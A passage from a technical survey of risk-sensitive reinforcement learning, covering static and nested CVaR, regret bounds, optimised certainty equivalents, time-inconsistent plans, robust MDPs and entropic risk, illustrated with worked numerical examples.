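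| Starting b | Left after a 0 | Left after a 2 | Best plan | b − shortfall/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.4 | safe after 0, either after 2 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | gamble after 0, either after 2 | 0.667 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | gamble after 0, safe after 2 | 1.133 |
| 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 | gamble after both | 1.000 |

The maximum is at b = 2.4, which is the τ-quantile of the total under the best plan. But the last column isn't concave in b. It is flat between 2.8 and 3, so a search that starts at 2.9 and takes small steps would find no improvement and stop at the plan that always gambles. Bäuerle and Ott warn of this and note that the function can't change too fast, so a fine enough search still works.

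The idea predates its use for CVaR. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a 1977 paper that used a "summary space" to maximise expected utility. The idea also works when randomised policies are allowed, but they bring no gain. For each fixed b the objective is an expectation, so some deterministic policy is always among the best, as *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

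A single table of actions based on the remaining threshold is optimal for every starting b. Chow and colleagues tracked the risk level instead, and Godbout and Durand constructed a decision process in which no single policy based on risk levels is optimal for every starting level.

Sometimes the state already contains the information about past rewards. Bäuerle and Ott computed optimal bets for a player who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8. To maximise the mean of the worst 87.7% of outcomes, she should bet everything each time and finish with either 160 or nothing. For the worst 2.5%, she should never bet. For the worst 50.8%, the best policy averaged about 12.3 in simulations, while betting everything averaged 0. The state here is the player's capital, which records all her past winnings, so a Markov policy can do everything a history-dependent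 one can. How restrictive a Markov comparison class is therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state.

A practical drawback of the method in larger problems is that the augmented process gives no reward until the episode ends, when it penalizes the agent for the shortfall. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites this sparsity as one reason practitioners resort to techniques such as capping rewards or training on a sequence of risk levels.

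### Regret bounds for unknown environments

All the bounds below compare the learner with every history-dependent policy. T is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, and S and A the numbers of states and actions.

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound for CVaR, as part of a result about weighted averages of quantiles. Their objective is

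$$\int_0^1 F^\dagger(u)\,dG(u),$$

where F†(u) is the u-quantile of the total reward and G distributes the weight over quantiles. CVaR spreads the weight evenly over the quantiles up to τ. The theorem requires G to have slope at most some constant L_G, which is 1/τ for CVaR. This excludes Value at Risk, which puts all its weight on one quantile. The theorem also assumes that the learner can compute the best policy for any known environment, and that the largest conceivable total has some positive probability under every policy.

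Their algorithm estimates the environment from past episodes and makes the estimate optimistic. It moves some probability from each observed transition to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward at every step. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$4H^{3/2}L_G\,S\sqrt{5SAT\log(4SAT/\delta)}.$$

With the total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this bound is of order √(S³AHT)/τ for CVaR. The paper's introduction gives a looser rate.

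Bastani and colleagues also extend the state augmentation to all these objectives. Any policy can be replaced with one that depends only on the state and the reward so far, and takes each action as often as the original does on average over the histories that lead to that state and reward. The joint distribution of state and reward so far stays the same at every step, so the distribution of the total does too. The paper's version averages over histories with *at most* the given reward, which doesn't work, because the histories must have exactly that reward. In the example, the paper's version would turn the best plan into one that gambles half the time after a 2, and the CVaR would drop from 1.133 to 1.067.

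Wang and colleagues improved the rate with an algorithm called CVaR-UCBVI. They assume that the learner knows the reward distributions and has to learn only the transitions, and that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the algorithm

1. estimates the transition probabilities from the counts so far;
2. works backwards through the equations for V_h, subtracting a bonus from the shortfall wherever data are scarce;
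3. picks the starting threshold with the highest estimated CVaR;
4. runs the resulting policy, subtracting each reward from the threshold.

If the bonus depends only on how often the learner has tried an action in a state, the main term of the regret is √(SAHT)/τ. A bonus that also uses the estimated variance removes the factor of √H and gives √(SAT)/τ.

Wang and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(SAT/τ) for τ below 1/2. The hard environments are trees in which each action leads to a new branch and only the last step gives a reward. Choosing a path through such a tree is like choosing an arm in a bandit with exponentially many arms, so the lower bound for CVaR bandits applies.

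That left a gap of 1/√τ between the bounds. The upper bound depends on the variance of the shortfall, which should be about τ if the learner's threshold is close to the τ-quantile. Wang and colleagues could show this only by assuming that, under every policy that uses the augmented state, the total reward has a continuous distribution with density above some minimum. With that assumption, they obtained an upper bound of √(SAT/τ). The assumption fails whenever rewards take finitely many values, as in the example.

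### From CVaR to other risk measures

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, observed that little of this is specific to CVaR. An *optimised certainty equivalent* has the form

$$U(X)=\max_b\{b+E[u(X-b)]\},$$

where the utility function u is concave and never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. One can picture an agent that takes b for certain and judges what is left by u. Setting u(t) = min(t/τ, 0) gives CVaR, and u(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β gives entropic risk. The paper also lists mean-variance, with a quadratic utility that it caps at the top so that it never falls. The cap makes this the monotone version by Maccheroni and colleagues.

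The same augmented state works for every such u. At the end of the episode, the agent receives u applied to the total reward minus the starting threshold. Any suitably optimistic algorithm for ordinary expected rewards can then run in the augmented process. Wang, Liang and colleagues prove that the risk regret is at most

$$B_u\cdot(\text{the ordinary algorithm's regret}),\qquad B_u=\max_{|t|\le1}|u(t)|,$$

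plus any slack in its optimism, where the ordinary algorithm's regret is measured for rewards of unit size. The factor B_u is 1/τ for CVaR, (e^β − 1)/β for entropic risk and 1 + θ/2 for monotone mean-variance. With finitely many states and actions, the result is a bound of order B_u√(SAHT).

The reduction also covers environments with too many states to list. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) had already treated CVaR when the transition probabilities factor through d unknown features. For this case, Wang, Liang and colleagues prove a bound of B_u H³Ad²√T for all optimised certainty equivalents. They prove another bound for environments in which an arbitrarily large part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions. This second bound assumes the total reward takes only finitely many values, and its algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

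Their experiment used a two-step process much like the example. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 0.75. At τ = 0.25, the best policy has a CVaR of 0.75, and no Markov policy does better than 0.5. Their optimistic algorithm reached 0.75 on average over ten runs. Neural networks trained by policy gradients levelled off at a Markov policy after about 2,000 steps and found the better policy only after about 8,000. Someone who stopped training at that plateau and compared the result only with Markov policies would have concluded that the networks had finished learning.

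Entropic risk is an exception because a reward already received adds the same amount to the entropic value of every remaining option. A Markov policy is therefore optimal, and the choice between the two comparison classes makes no difference.

### Removing the continuity assumption

In August 2026 Chen showed that CVaR-UCBVI achieves √(SAT/τ) regret without assuming continuity. The comparison with a target of zero, which bounds the shortfall of a single arm, also works for a threshold that the learner chooses from estimates, because the estimated mean shortfall at that threshold is at most τ. The true mean shortfall can exceed τ only by the estimation error, which shrinks as the learner gathers data. The threshold doesn't need to be near the true quantile.

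With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

$$25L\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{\tau}}+\frac{300}{\tau}SAHT^{1/4}L^2+\frac{400}{\tau}S^2AHL^3,$$

where L is the larger of 1 and log(HSAT/δ). The same argument sharpens the CVaR case of the reduction, but not the bounds for other utilities.

| Result | Objective | Main term, total reward in [0, 1] | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | weighted quantiles (rate for CVaR) | √(S³AHT)/τ | unknown |
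| Wang and colleagues | CVaR | √(SAT)/τ | known |
| Wang and colleagues, with a density assumption | CVaR | √(SAT/τ) | known |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | optimised certainty equivalents | B_u√(SAHT) | known |
| Chen | CVaR | √(SAT/τ) | known |
| Lower bound, τ < 1/2 | CVaR | √(SAT/τ) | known |

In the trees used for the lower bound, past rewards are all zero and the state records the whole path, so history-dependent policies have no advantage over Markov ones. The lower bound therefore applies to regret against either class, while Chen's upper bound applies to regret against the larger class, the history-dependent policies. For large T, competing with policies that use past rewards is no harder, up to logarithmic factors, than competing with policies that don't, because the learner already knows how the remaining threshold changes and has nothing extra to estimate.

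For a problem the size of the example, with S = A = H = 2, τ = 3/4 and δ = 0.05, ignoring the first reward loses 0.022 per episode when the total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Chen's bound falls below that loss only after about 120 billion episodes. The algorithm surely learns faster than its proof guarantees, but before that point the theorem alone doesn't distinguish it from a learner that always plays safe.

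A learner can't store the shortfall for every real number b, so it rounds rewards to a grid of width η, which adds at most THη/τ to the regret. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/√T, but the added term is then H√T/τ, which grows with T as fast as the main term. A width of 1/T makes the added term negligible but slows the computation.

### When the agent would rather change its plan

An agent that reconsiders after the first reward may abandon the best plan in the example. Suppose the first reward is 0 and the agent applies CVaR at τ = 3/4 again, this time to the reward still to come. The gamble is now worth 1/3, less than the sure 0.4, so the agent would play safe even though its optimal plan was to gamble. It would also play safe after a 2, so the CVaR of its total reward is 1.067.

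The economist Robert Strotz studied such conflicts in 1955. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) lists three ways to respond. The agent can replan at every step without foreseeing that it will replan again, commit itself to the original plan, or choose the best plan that its later selves will be willing to follow. To distinguish the three, suppose the agent first chooses between the two-step episode and a sure total of 1.1.

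| Agent | First choice | After a 0 | CVaR judged from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to its plan | episode | gambles | 1.133 |
| Foresees its later choices | sure 1.1 | – | 1.100 |
| Replans naively | episode | plays safe | 1.067 |

The naive agent enters the episode because it expects 1.133, then abandons the plan that would have achieved it. Some widely used algorithms behave like this. Wang, Liang and colleagues point out that distributional reinforcement learning methods often estimate the distribution of future rewards at each step and pick the action with the best risk value.

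All the regret bounds above use the committed plan as the comparator. This is reasonable for a learning algorithm, because a program can fix a policy and a threshold before the episode begins and then keep to them. It is also the right standard if the people who bear the risk care about the distribution of episode totals, as the owner of a fleet of delivery robots might. Comparing the learner with the agent that foresees its later choices would be too lenient. In the original two-step episode, that agent achieves 1.067, so a learner that follows the best plan would have a regret of −0.067 per episode.

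The case is different if the agent's later preferences deserve respect in their own right. A patient who agreed to a risky second treatment if the first one failed may refuse it when the time comes, and a doctor can't dismiss the refusal as a failure to optimise. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) raises the related safety concern that a static objective can let the agent enter very risky states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control. In the example, the agent gambles precisely when the episode has started badly. Applying the risk measure at every step avoids this, but it changes the objective as well as the comparator.

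One can also dispute whether the committed agent is inconsistent. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that time-consistency is a property of a policy relative to a system of preferences. If the agent's goal is to minimise its shortfall below 2.4, it lowers the target to 0.4 after receiving 2, keeps it at 2.4 after receiving 0, and never wishes to deviate. Bäuerle and Ott propose this reading, in which the agent starts by choosing a threshold instead of τ. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, Shapiro and Li construct step-by-step risk measures under which it is time-consistent. In the example, using the mean after a 0 and CVaR at τ = 1/2 after a 2 is enough. Since nearly any sensible plan can be made consistent in this way, consistency does little to settle which comparator is fair. That depends more on whether people actually hold the initial objective.

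Under that objective, once the agent has met its threshold, every remaining action leaves a shortfall of zero if no later reward can be negative. The agent may then throw away reward without lowering its CVaR. A weighted average of the mean and CVaR, which is also an optimised certainty equivalent, removes this indifference.

### The infra-Bayesian comparator

Infra-regret also compares the learner with all policies, including those that respond to past rewards, and judges each from the start by its worst-case expected value under a hypothesis. In the example, the hypothesis corresponding to CVaR at τ = 3/4 lets nature multiply the probability of any course of events by up to 4/3. The first reward and the gamble have four equally likely joint outcomes, so nature can give each a probability of up to 1/3. The best plan again gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 2, with a worst-case value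 of 1.133.

An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't want to drop this plan. Like the agent in the lamp example, it keeps track of the branch that did not happen: after a first reward of 0, it still counts the value it would have obtained after a 2. Let p be the probability that nature gives to a 0 followed by a losing gamble, and q the probability of a 0 followed by a winning one. If the agent would have played safe after a 2, its two options are now worth

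$$\text{gamble: }\min_{p,q}\{q+2.4(1-p-q)\}=1.133,\qquad \text{safe: }\min_{p,q}\{0.4(p+q)+2.4(1-p-q)\}=1.067.$$

In both cases nature's worst choice is p = q = 1/3, and the agent gambles, as planned. The value it carries over from the other branch plays the same role as the remaining threshold. The objection to judging plans from the start is therefore weaker against infra-regret, because the agent's later preferences agree with its earlier ones. They agree only because the agent still gives weight to a branch that it knows did not happen.

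The two comparators assign the same value to a deterministic policy in a single episode. Over many episodes, they agree only if the hypothesis gives nature a new budget each time. If nature instead has a single budget of 4/3 for 10,000 episodes, it can lower the expected reward per episode only slightly. Always gambling then has a worst-case value of about 1.495 per episode, close to its mean of 1.5. Playing safe after a 2, which is best for a single episode, would lower the mean to 1.45, so it is no longer best over all 10,000 episodes.

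## Markov risk measures: applying risk at every step

Under a static objective, nature has one budget for distorting the probabilities of a whole episode. A nested objective applies the risk functional at every step to the value of what follows, so nature gets a new budget each time. An agent with a nested objective has no reason to abandon its plan halfway and doesn't need to remember past rewards. But its value is harder to relate to the distribution of the total reward, and in some environments learning takes far longer.

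### From consistency over time to a Bellman equation

Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced Markov risk measures in 2010. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, restate the theory for costs. In rewards, it starts from a family of values, one for each step. $U_h(R_h,\dots,R_H)$ is the value at step h of the rewards from then on, given the history so far. Each $U_h$ must be monotone and give the value 0 to a stream of zeros. A reward received now must add exactly its own amount:

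$$U_h(R_h,R_{h+1},\dots,R_H)=R_h+U_h(0,R_{h+1},\dots,R_H).$$

The family is *time-consistent* if it also meets the following condition. Suppose two streams give the same reward now, and the first is worth at least as much as the second at the next step, whatever happens in between. Then the first must be worth at least as much now. Static CVaR violates this condition, which is why the agent in the earlier two-step episode with τ = 3/4 prefers to drop its best plan after a first reward of 0.

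Time consistency forces the value to be nested. Let v be the value that the later rewards will have at the next step, which depends on what happens in between. A single payment of v at the next step, with nothing afterwards, is also worth v at that point. Applying the condition in both directions shows that the two streams are worth the same now. The future therefore matters only through v, and

$$U_h(R_h,\dots,R_H)=R_h+u_h\big(U_{h+1}(R_{h+1},\dots,R_H)\big),$$

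where $u_h$ is a one-step risk functional.

So far $u_h$ may still depend on the whole history. The *Markov condition* requires that the value of any function of the next state depend only on the current state and on the next state's distribution. With the same functional U in every state, the best attainable value then satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_h(s,a)+U_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot|s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big\},\qquad V_{H+1}=0.$$

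This is the ordinary Bellman equation, with U in place of the mean. (If the reward is random too, U applies to the sum of the reward and the next value.)

A Markov policy is optimal by backward induction. Suppose that from step h + 1 onwards some Markov policy attains $V_{h+1}(s')$ in every state s′, and that no policy can get more, even if it remembers the past. By monotonicity, no policy can get more than the right-hand side of the Bellman equation at step h. Rewards already received add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect the choice. In the two-step episode, the nested agent plays safe after both a 0 and a 2, for a value of 1.067.

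This argument covers deterministic policies. In *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012) showed that a randomised policy can be strictly better under some risk measures. The earlier pair of arms is a one-step example, since each was worth at most 1.5 alone but an equal mixture was worth 2. This cannot happen under CVaR because it is convex in the distribution.

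### A robust decision process

If U is coherent, the dual formula applies at each step. Ruszczyński and Shapiro, in *Conditional Risk Mappings*, prove a representation of this kind for one-step functionals that depend on the information available. Substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal Q_h(s,a)}\Big\{r_h(s,a)+E_{s'\sim Q}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

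This describes a *robust MDP*, a decision process in which nature picks the next-state distribution from a set $\mathcal Q_h(s,a)$ each time the agent acts. Xu, Gao and He note the equivalence for the coherent risk measures they study in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023).

Backward induction shows that the nested value of a policy is the lowest expected total reward nature can force. Assume this holds from step h + 1. Nature's later choices in one state don't restrict its choices in another, so it can force the lowest value in every next state at once. For any Q it picks now, the lowest expected total is therefore the current reward plus the mean of those values under Q. Minimizing over Q gives the nested value at step h. This argument fails when nature has one budget for the whole episode, because what it uses now limits what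 it can do later.

For CVaR, the difference between the two objectives lies in the constraint on nature's factors δ_t, by which it multiplies transition probabilities:

$$\text{static: }\ \delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_H\le\frac1\tau,\qquad\qquad \text{nested: }\ \delta_t\le\frac1\tau\ \text{ for every } t.$$

For 100 independent tosses of the 0.8 coin at τ = 1/2, the static value was about 76.8. The number of successes is roughly normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 4, and the mean of the lower half of a normal distribution is about 0.80 standard deviations below its centre. Under the nested constraint, nature can double the chance of failure on every toss from 0.2 to 0.4, so the value is only 60.

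To make 60 successes typical, nature has to make a typical sequence about 35,000 times likelier than it really is (2⁴⁰ × 0.75⁶⁰). The static budget allows a factor of 2. Renewing the budget at intermediate intervals gives values in between:

| When nature gets a new budget of 2 | Value of 100 tosses |
|---|---|
| Never: one budget for all 100 tosses | 76.8 |
| Every ten tosses | 70.3 |
| Every toss | 60 |

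The gap takes a few tosses to open. For up to three tosses, the static and nested values are equal.

Xu and colleagues remark that recursive objectives tend to lead to more conservative actions. This is only a tendency, since the nested value can also be higher than the static one. Suppose the agent receives either a sure 0.5 or one toss of the 0.8 coin, with equal probability. At τ = 1/2 the toss is worth 0.6, so the worst half of the first step is the sure 0.5, and the nested value is 0.5. The total is 0 with probability 0.1, 0.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4, so its static CVaR is 0.4. Nature achieves this lower value by multiplying the probability of the coin branch by 0.4 and the probability of failure within it by 5, which makes failure certain there. The product is 2, which the static budget allows, but the nested constraint rules out a factor of 5 at any single step.

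A robust MDP is also a crisp hypothesis in the infra-Bayesian sense. The nested value of a policy is its worst-case expected reward under that hypothesis, even if the policy uses the whole history. Unlike in the static case, the two values still agree over many episodes. If nature chooses afresh at every step, the worst case over T episodes is T times the worst case over one.

### Regret bounds for nested CVaR

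The regret over T episodes is the sum of $V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1)$, where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode k and both values are nested. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and as before there are S states, A actions and H steps. The comparison class contains every deterministic policy, because the best of them is a Markov policy.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for this objective, which they call iterated CVaR. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and solves the Bellman equation backwards. To each action's estimated value it adds a bonus of $(H/\tau)\sqrt{L/n}$, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state and L is a logarithm. Let p be the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at any step. Up to logarithms,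 the regret is at most of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt p},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau^{H-1}}}\Big\}\cdot\frac{H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}}{\tau}.$$

The factor 1/τ at the end reflects how sensitive CVaR is to errors in the estimated probabilities, as in a bandit. The minimum in front does not appear in the bandit case and comes from rarely visited states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, these states contribute little to the expected reward, so mistakes there add little regret. Under nested CVaR, a state's weight is the probability of reaching it after nature has reweighted every earlier transition. By step h, this weight can be up to $1/\tau^{h-1}$ times the real probability, though it can never exceed 1. The learner may therefore have almost no data about a state that nearly determines the value.

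Du and colleagues use a chain of states to show that this can't be avoided in general. Each state leads to the next with a probability μ slightly above τ, and otherwise to a state with better prospects. The worst fraction τ of outcomes then consists entirely of moves to the next state in the chain, so nature leads the agent to the end of the chain with certainty. There, one action leads to a bad state with probability τ − η, and the others do so with probability τ.

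For large T, the size of the regret follows from counting visits. If the learner reaches the last link in a fraction p of episodes, it gets about pT/A tries of each action there. It can't distinguish failure rates of τ and τ − η until that number is about τ/η², so differences up to η ≈ √(τA/(pT)) go unnoticed. A wrong choice lowers the nested value by about Hη/τ in *every* episode, including those in which the agent never reaches the last link. Multiplying by T gives

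$$H\sqrt{\frac{AT}{\tau p}},$$

which is the lower bound that Du and colleagues prove. With μ = 0.1 and four links, the learner reaches the last one in one episode out of 1,000, and an agent that cared about expected reward could almost ignore it. Another environment gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{AT/\tau^{H-1}}$, so the exponential dependence on H is unavoidable too when rare states are rare enough.

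These bounds describe worst cases, and many environments are easier. The exponential factor is 400 for τ = 0.05 and H = 5, and it would be about 8 × 10¹⁴ for 100 tosses of the coin at τ = 1/2. But in the coin example the state needs to record only the last toss, so p is 0.2 and the minimum is about 2.2.

Du and colleagues also ran simulations in which one action leads to a state that pays 0.4 with probability 0.999 and to a state that pays nothing otherwise. The other actions lead with equal probability to states that pay 1 and 0. At τ = 0.05, the first action has a CVaR of 0.392 and the others have a CVaR of 0. Over 10,000 episodes, their algorithm had much lower regret than EULER, which maximises expected reward, and RSVI2, which maximises entropic risk. The comparison with EULER is uneven because the risky actions have the higher mean, 0.5 against about 0.4. Once EULER learns to choose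 them, its regret under nested CVaR grows linearly.

### The worst path

As τ tends to zero, nested CVaR becomes the minimum over next states that have positive probability, and the agent maximises the lowest total reward that could occur. The bounds above become useless in this limit because they contain 1/τ, but Du and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret, with high probability, stops growing.

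The algorithm values each action by the worst next state it has seen so far and picks the action with the highest value, without adding an exploration bonus. It can only overestimate an action's value, because an unseen next state can lower the minimum but never raise it. If it overestimates an action, it keeps choosing that action until it sees the missing bad outcome. Once the learner knows which transitions are possible, their exact probabilities don't matter.

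The bound on the total regret is of order

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{H}{v(s,a)\,q(s,a)}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

Here v(s,a) is the smallest positive probability with which any policy tries action a in state s during an episode, and q(s,a) is the smallest positive transition probability after that action. A lower bound has the same two factors in the denominator. The constant can be very large. For example, if a disaster follows an action once in 10,000 tries, the learner needs about 30,000 tries to see it with 95% probability, and until it sees one, it can't tell whether the disaster is rare or impossible.

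### Other risk functionals

Xu and colleagues extend the analysis to nested versions of the optimised certainty equivalents, in which the agent takes the best sure amount b and judges the rest by a concave utility u. Their regret bound is of order

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}|u(-(H-h))|\,S\sqrt{AT\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}u'(-(H-i))}.$$

The term |u(−(H−h))| comes from the exploration bonus and measures how much estimation errors matter over the remaining steps. At the optimal b, the worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of each next state by the slope of u there, so the slopes u′ in the product limit how far nature can reweight each transition. For the mean, the slope is 1 and the product disappears. For CVaR, the slope is 1/τ, which brings back the exponential factor. For small τ, this bound improves on Du and colleagues' bound by a factor of H².

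For monotone mean-variance with penalty θ/2, the slope can reach 1 + θH, and the bound becomes

$$(1+\theta H)^{(H-1)/2}\Big(H^2+\frac{\theta H^3}{2}\Big)S\sqrt{AT}.$$

The corresponding lower bound is only of order $(H+\theta H^2/8)\sqrt{SAHT}$. Xu and colleagues attribute the exponential gap in H between their upper and lower bounds to the step that replaces U with a linear function. The lower bound of Du and colleagues shows that regret can grow exponentially in H for CVaR, but the bounds of Xu and colleagues don't settle whether it can for mean-variance.

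Liang and Luo (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, drop concavity and assume only that U changes at a limited rate when the distribution changes. Their bound is of order

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}L_{\infty,h}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}L_{1,i}\Big)S\sqrt{AT}.$$

$L_{1,i}$ limits how fast the risk measure can change with the Wasserstein distance, and $L_{\infty,h}$ limits how fast it can change with the largest gap between the distribution functions. For CVaR these constants are 1/τ and (H−h)/τ. The product has no square root here, so the bound is looser than the one for certainty equivalents, whose proof uses concavity. When every suboptimal action is worse by at least Δ, Liang and Luo also prove a regret bound of order log T, multiplied by the square of the same sum of constants and divided by Δ.

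The worst case is a coherent risk measure that falls outside their class, although they describe the class as containing all coherent risk measures. Its value for a coin jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as failure has any positive probability, so it has no Lipschitz constant. This discontinuity is also why the worst path needs a separate algorithm.

### Learning from a simulator

The exponential factors come from the difficulty of reaching states, as results for learners with a simulator confirm. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, let the learner draw a next state from any state and action it likes. The process never ends, but a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards, so 1/(1−γ) plays the role of the horizon. To find a policy within ε of the best, the learner needs at most about

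$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\tau^2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, and in the worst case at least about (1−γτ)τ times as many. At τ = 0.05 the two bounds differ by a factor of about 20, and neither contains a power of 1/τ that grows with the horizon.

If an estimate of V is within ε of the true value in every state, the CVaR computed from it is also within ε of the true CVaR, because the weights on the states sum to one under any reweighting. Discounting then multiplies the error by γ at each step. A learner with a simulator can make the error small in every state, while one that learns only from its own episodes gets accurate estimates only in the states it visits often.

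Ruszczyński and Zhang study environments with too many states to list. They assume that the risk of the next step is a weighted average of d unknown risk functionals, with weights given by known features of the state and action. They also use a different risk measure, whose simplest example, in terms of rewards, draws N possible next states and takes the expected value of the worst one. For the 0.8 coin with N = 2, this is the probability that both draws succeed, 0.64, so 100 tosses are worth 64. The minimum of two draws is an unbiased estimate of this value, whereas estimating CVaR accurately at a single state can take many samples.

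Their regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}HN^{H-1}\sqrt T$ for N ≥ 2. The factor $N^{H-1}$ appears because nature can make a bad next state up to N times as likely at every step. Averaging the worst draw with the ordinary mean, with weight κ on the worst draw, lowers the base of the exponential from N to 1 + κ(N−1). During an episode, the algorithm must observe N possible successors of each state before it continues from one of them, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real robot or patient.

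### What does a nested value measure?

*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) acknowledges that nested risk is convenient but calls it "typically hard to interpret". In the coin example, with 100 tosses a day, the mean over the worst half of days is 76.8. The nested value is 60, which is the mean of roughly the worst six days in a million. If the agent saw the results only in batches of ten, its nested value would rise to 70.3, even though the daily totals would be the same. The designer's choice of step length therefore affects how cautious the agent is.

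Du and colleagues defend the nested objective for settings such as medicine, where avoiding catastrophic states matters at every stage. They compare two treatments at τ = 0.05 and conclude that static CVaR favors the one more likely to kill the patient. But they mistakenly count 4.99% of patients on the safer treatment as partly recovered, when only 1.98% are. With the correct figure, both objectives favor the safer treatment.

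Static and nested CVaR lead to different choices in a modified example. Death scores 0 and a full cure scores 1. A treatment has two stages, each of which goes wrong with probability 0.05. The patient dies if both stages go wrong, is cured if neither does, and otherwise ends up at 0.6. The alternative leaves every patient at 0.5. The treatment's static CVaR is 0.57, so a static agent chooses it. Its nested CVaR is 0, the same as certain death, although it cures 90% of patients and kills one in 400. A nested agent therefore chooses the alternative and avoids the risk of death, but its valuation of the treatment would be hard to explain to a patient.

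The main reply is that consistency over time leaves few options, since any value that meets the conditions at the start of this section is nested. Only entropic risk, with the mean and the worst case as its limits, depends solely on the distribution of the total and also leads the agent to stick to its plans. *RASR* (2022) credits this uniqueness result to Kupper and Schachermayer.

The reply justifies the nested form but not the use of τ = 1/2 at every step. Using τ = 0.86 for each toss would raise the nested value of 100 tosses to the static value of 76.8. This τ is specific to the coin and the number of tosses, so a designer would have to recalibrate it for each environment, and could do so only after learning the transition probabilities.

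On the ambiguity reading, 60 is the mean total that the agent can count on. But the regret bounds above don't apply to that reading, because they all assume that the learner's data come from fixed reference probabilities rather than from nature's choices.

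## Entropic risk and KL-penalised robust decision processes

With entropic risk, the static and nested objectives coincide, because nature's penalty for changing the distribution of a whole episode equals the expected sum of its penalties at the individual steps. The agent can therefore judge an episode by its total reward and still stick to its plans. However, learning time can grow exponentially with β times the largest total reward.

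### Nature's choice on a single coin

The dual formula for entropic risk is the Donsker–Varadhan identity, named after Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan, who used it in the 1970s to study rare events. A coin with two outcomes is enough to derive it. Suppose the coin pays 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and nature changes the failure probability to q. The value, including the penalty, is

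$$(1-q)+\frac1\beta\Big[q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

So nature multiplies the odds of failure by $e^\beta$. Substituting this q back in gives $-\frac1\beta\log\big(p+(1-p)e^{-\beta}\big)$, which is the entropic value of the coin.

For the 0.8 coin at β = 1, the odds of failure rise from 0.25 to 0.68, which gives the failure probability of 0.405 and the value of 0.705 found earlier. At β = 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so failure is almost certain and nearly all of the value of 0.161 comes from the penalty. If success pays x instead of 1, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{\beta x}$, so nature distorts the probabilities more when the payoff is larger.

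### From one coin to an episode

Fix a deterministic policy, and let P be the distribution of trajectories under the reference model. Nature picks another distribution Q, whose next-state probabilities $Q_h$ may depend on the whole history. The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, so log(dQ/dP) is a sum of one logarithm per step. Taking the mean under Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

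$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=E_Q\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(Q_h\|P_h)\Big].$$

The entropic value of the total reward R is therefore

$$U_\beta(R)=\min_Q E_Q\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(r_h+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q_h\|P_h)\Big)\Big].$$

Since this is a sum over steps, nature can minimise it by working backwards. If the agent also picks the best action at each step, the result is the Bellman equation

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r_h(s,a)+\min_Q\Big(E_{s'\sim Q}[V_{h+1}(s')]+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,P_h(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big)\Big\}.$$

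The inner minimum equals $-\frac1\beta\log E_{s'\sim P_h}[e^{-\beta V_{h+1}(s')}]$, the one-step entropic value. Applying entropic risk once to the total reward therefore gives the same value as applying it at every step. Xu and colleagues point out that this equality generally fails for other optimised certainty equivalents.

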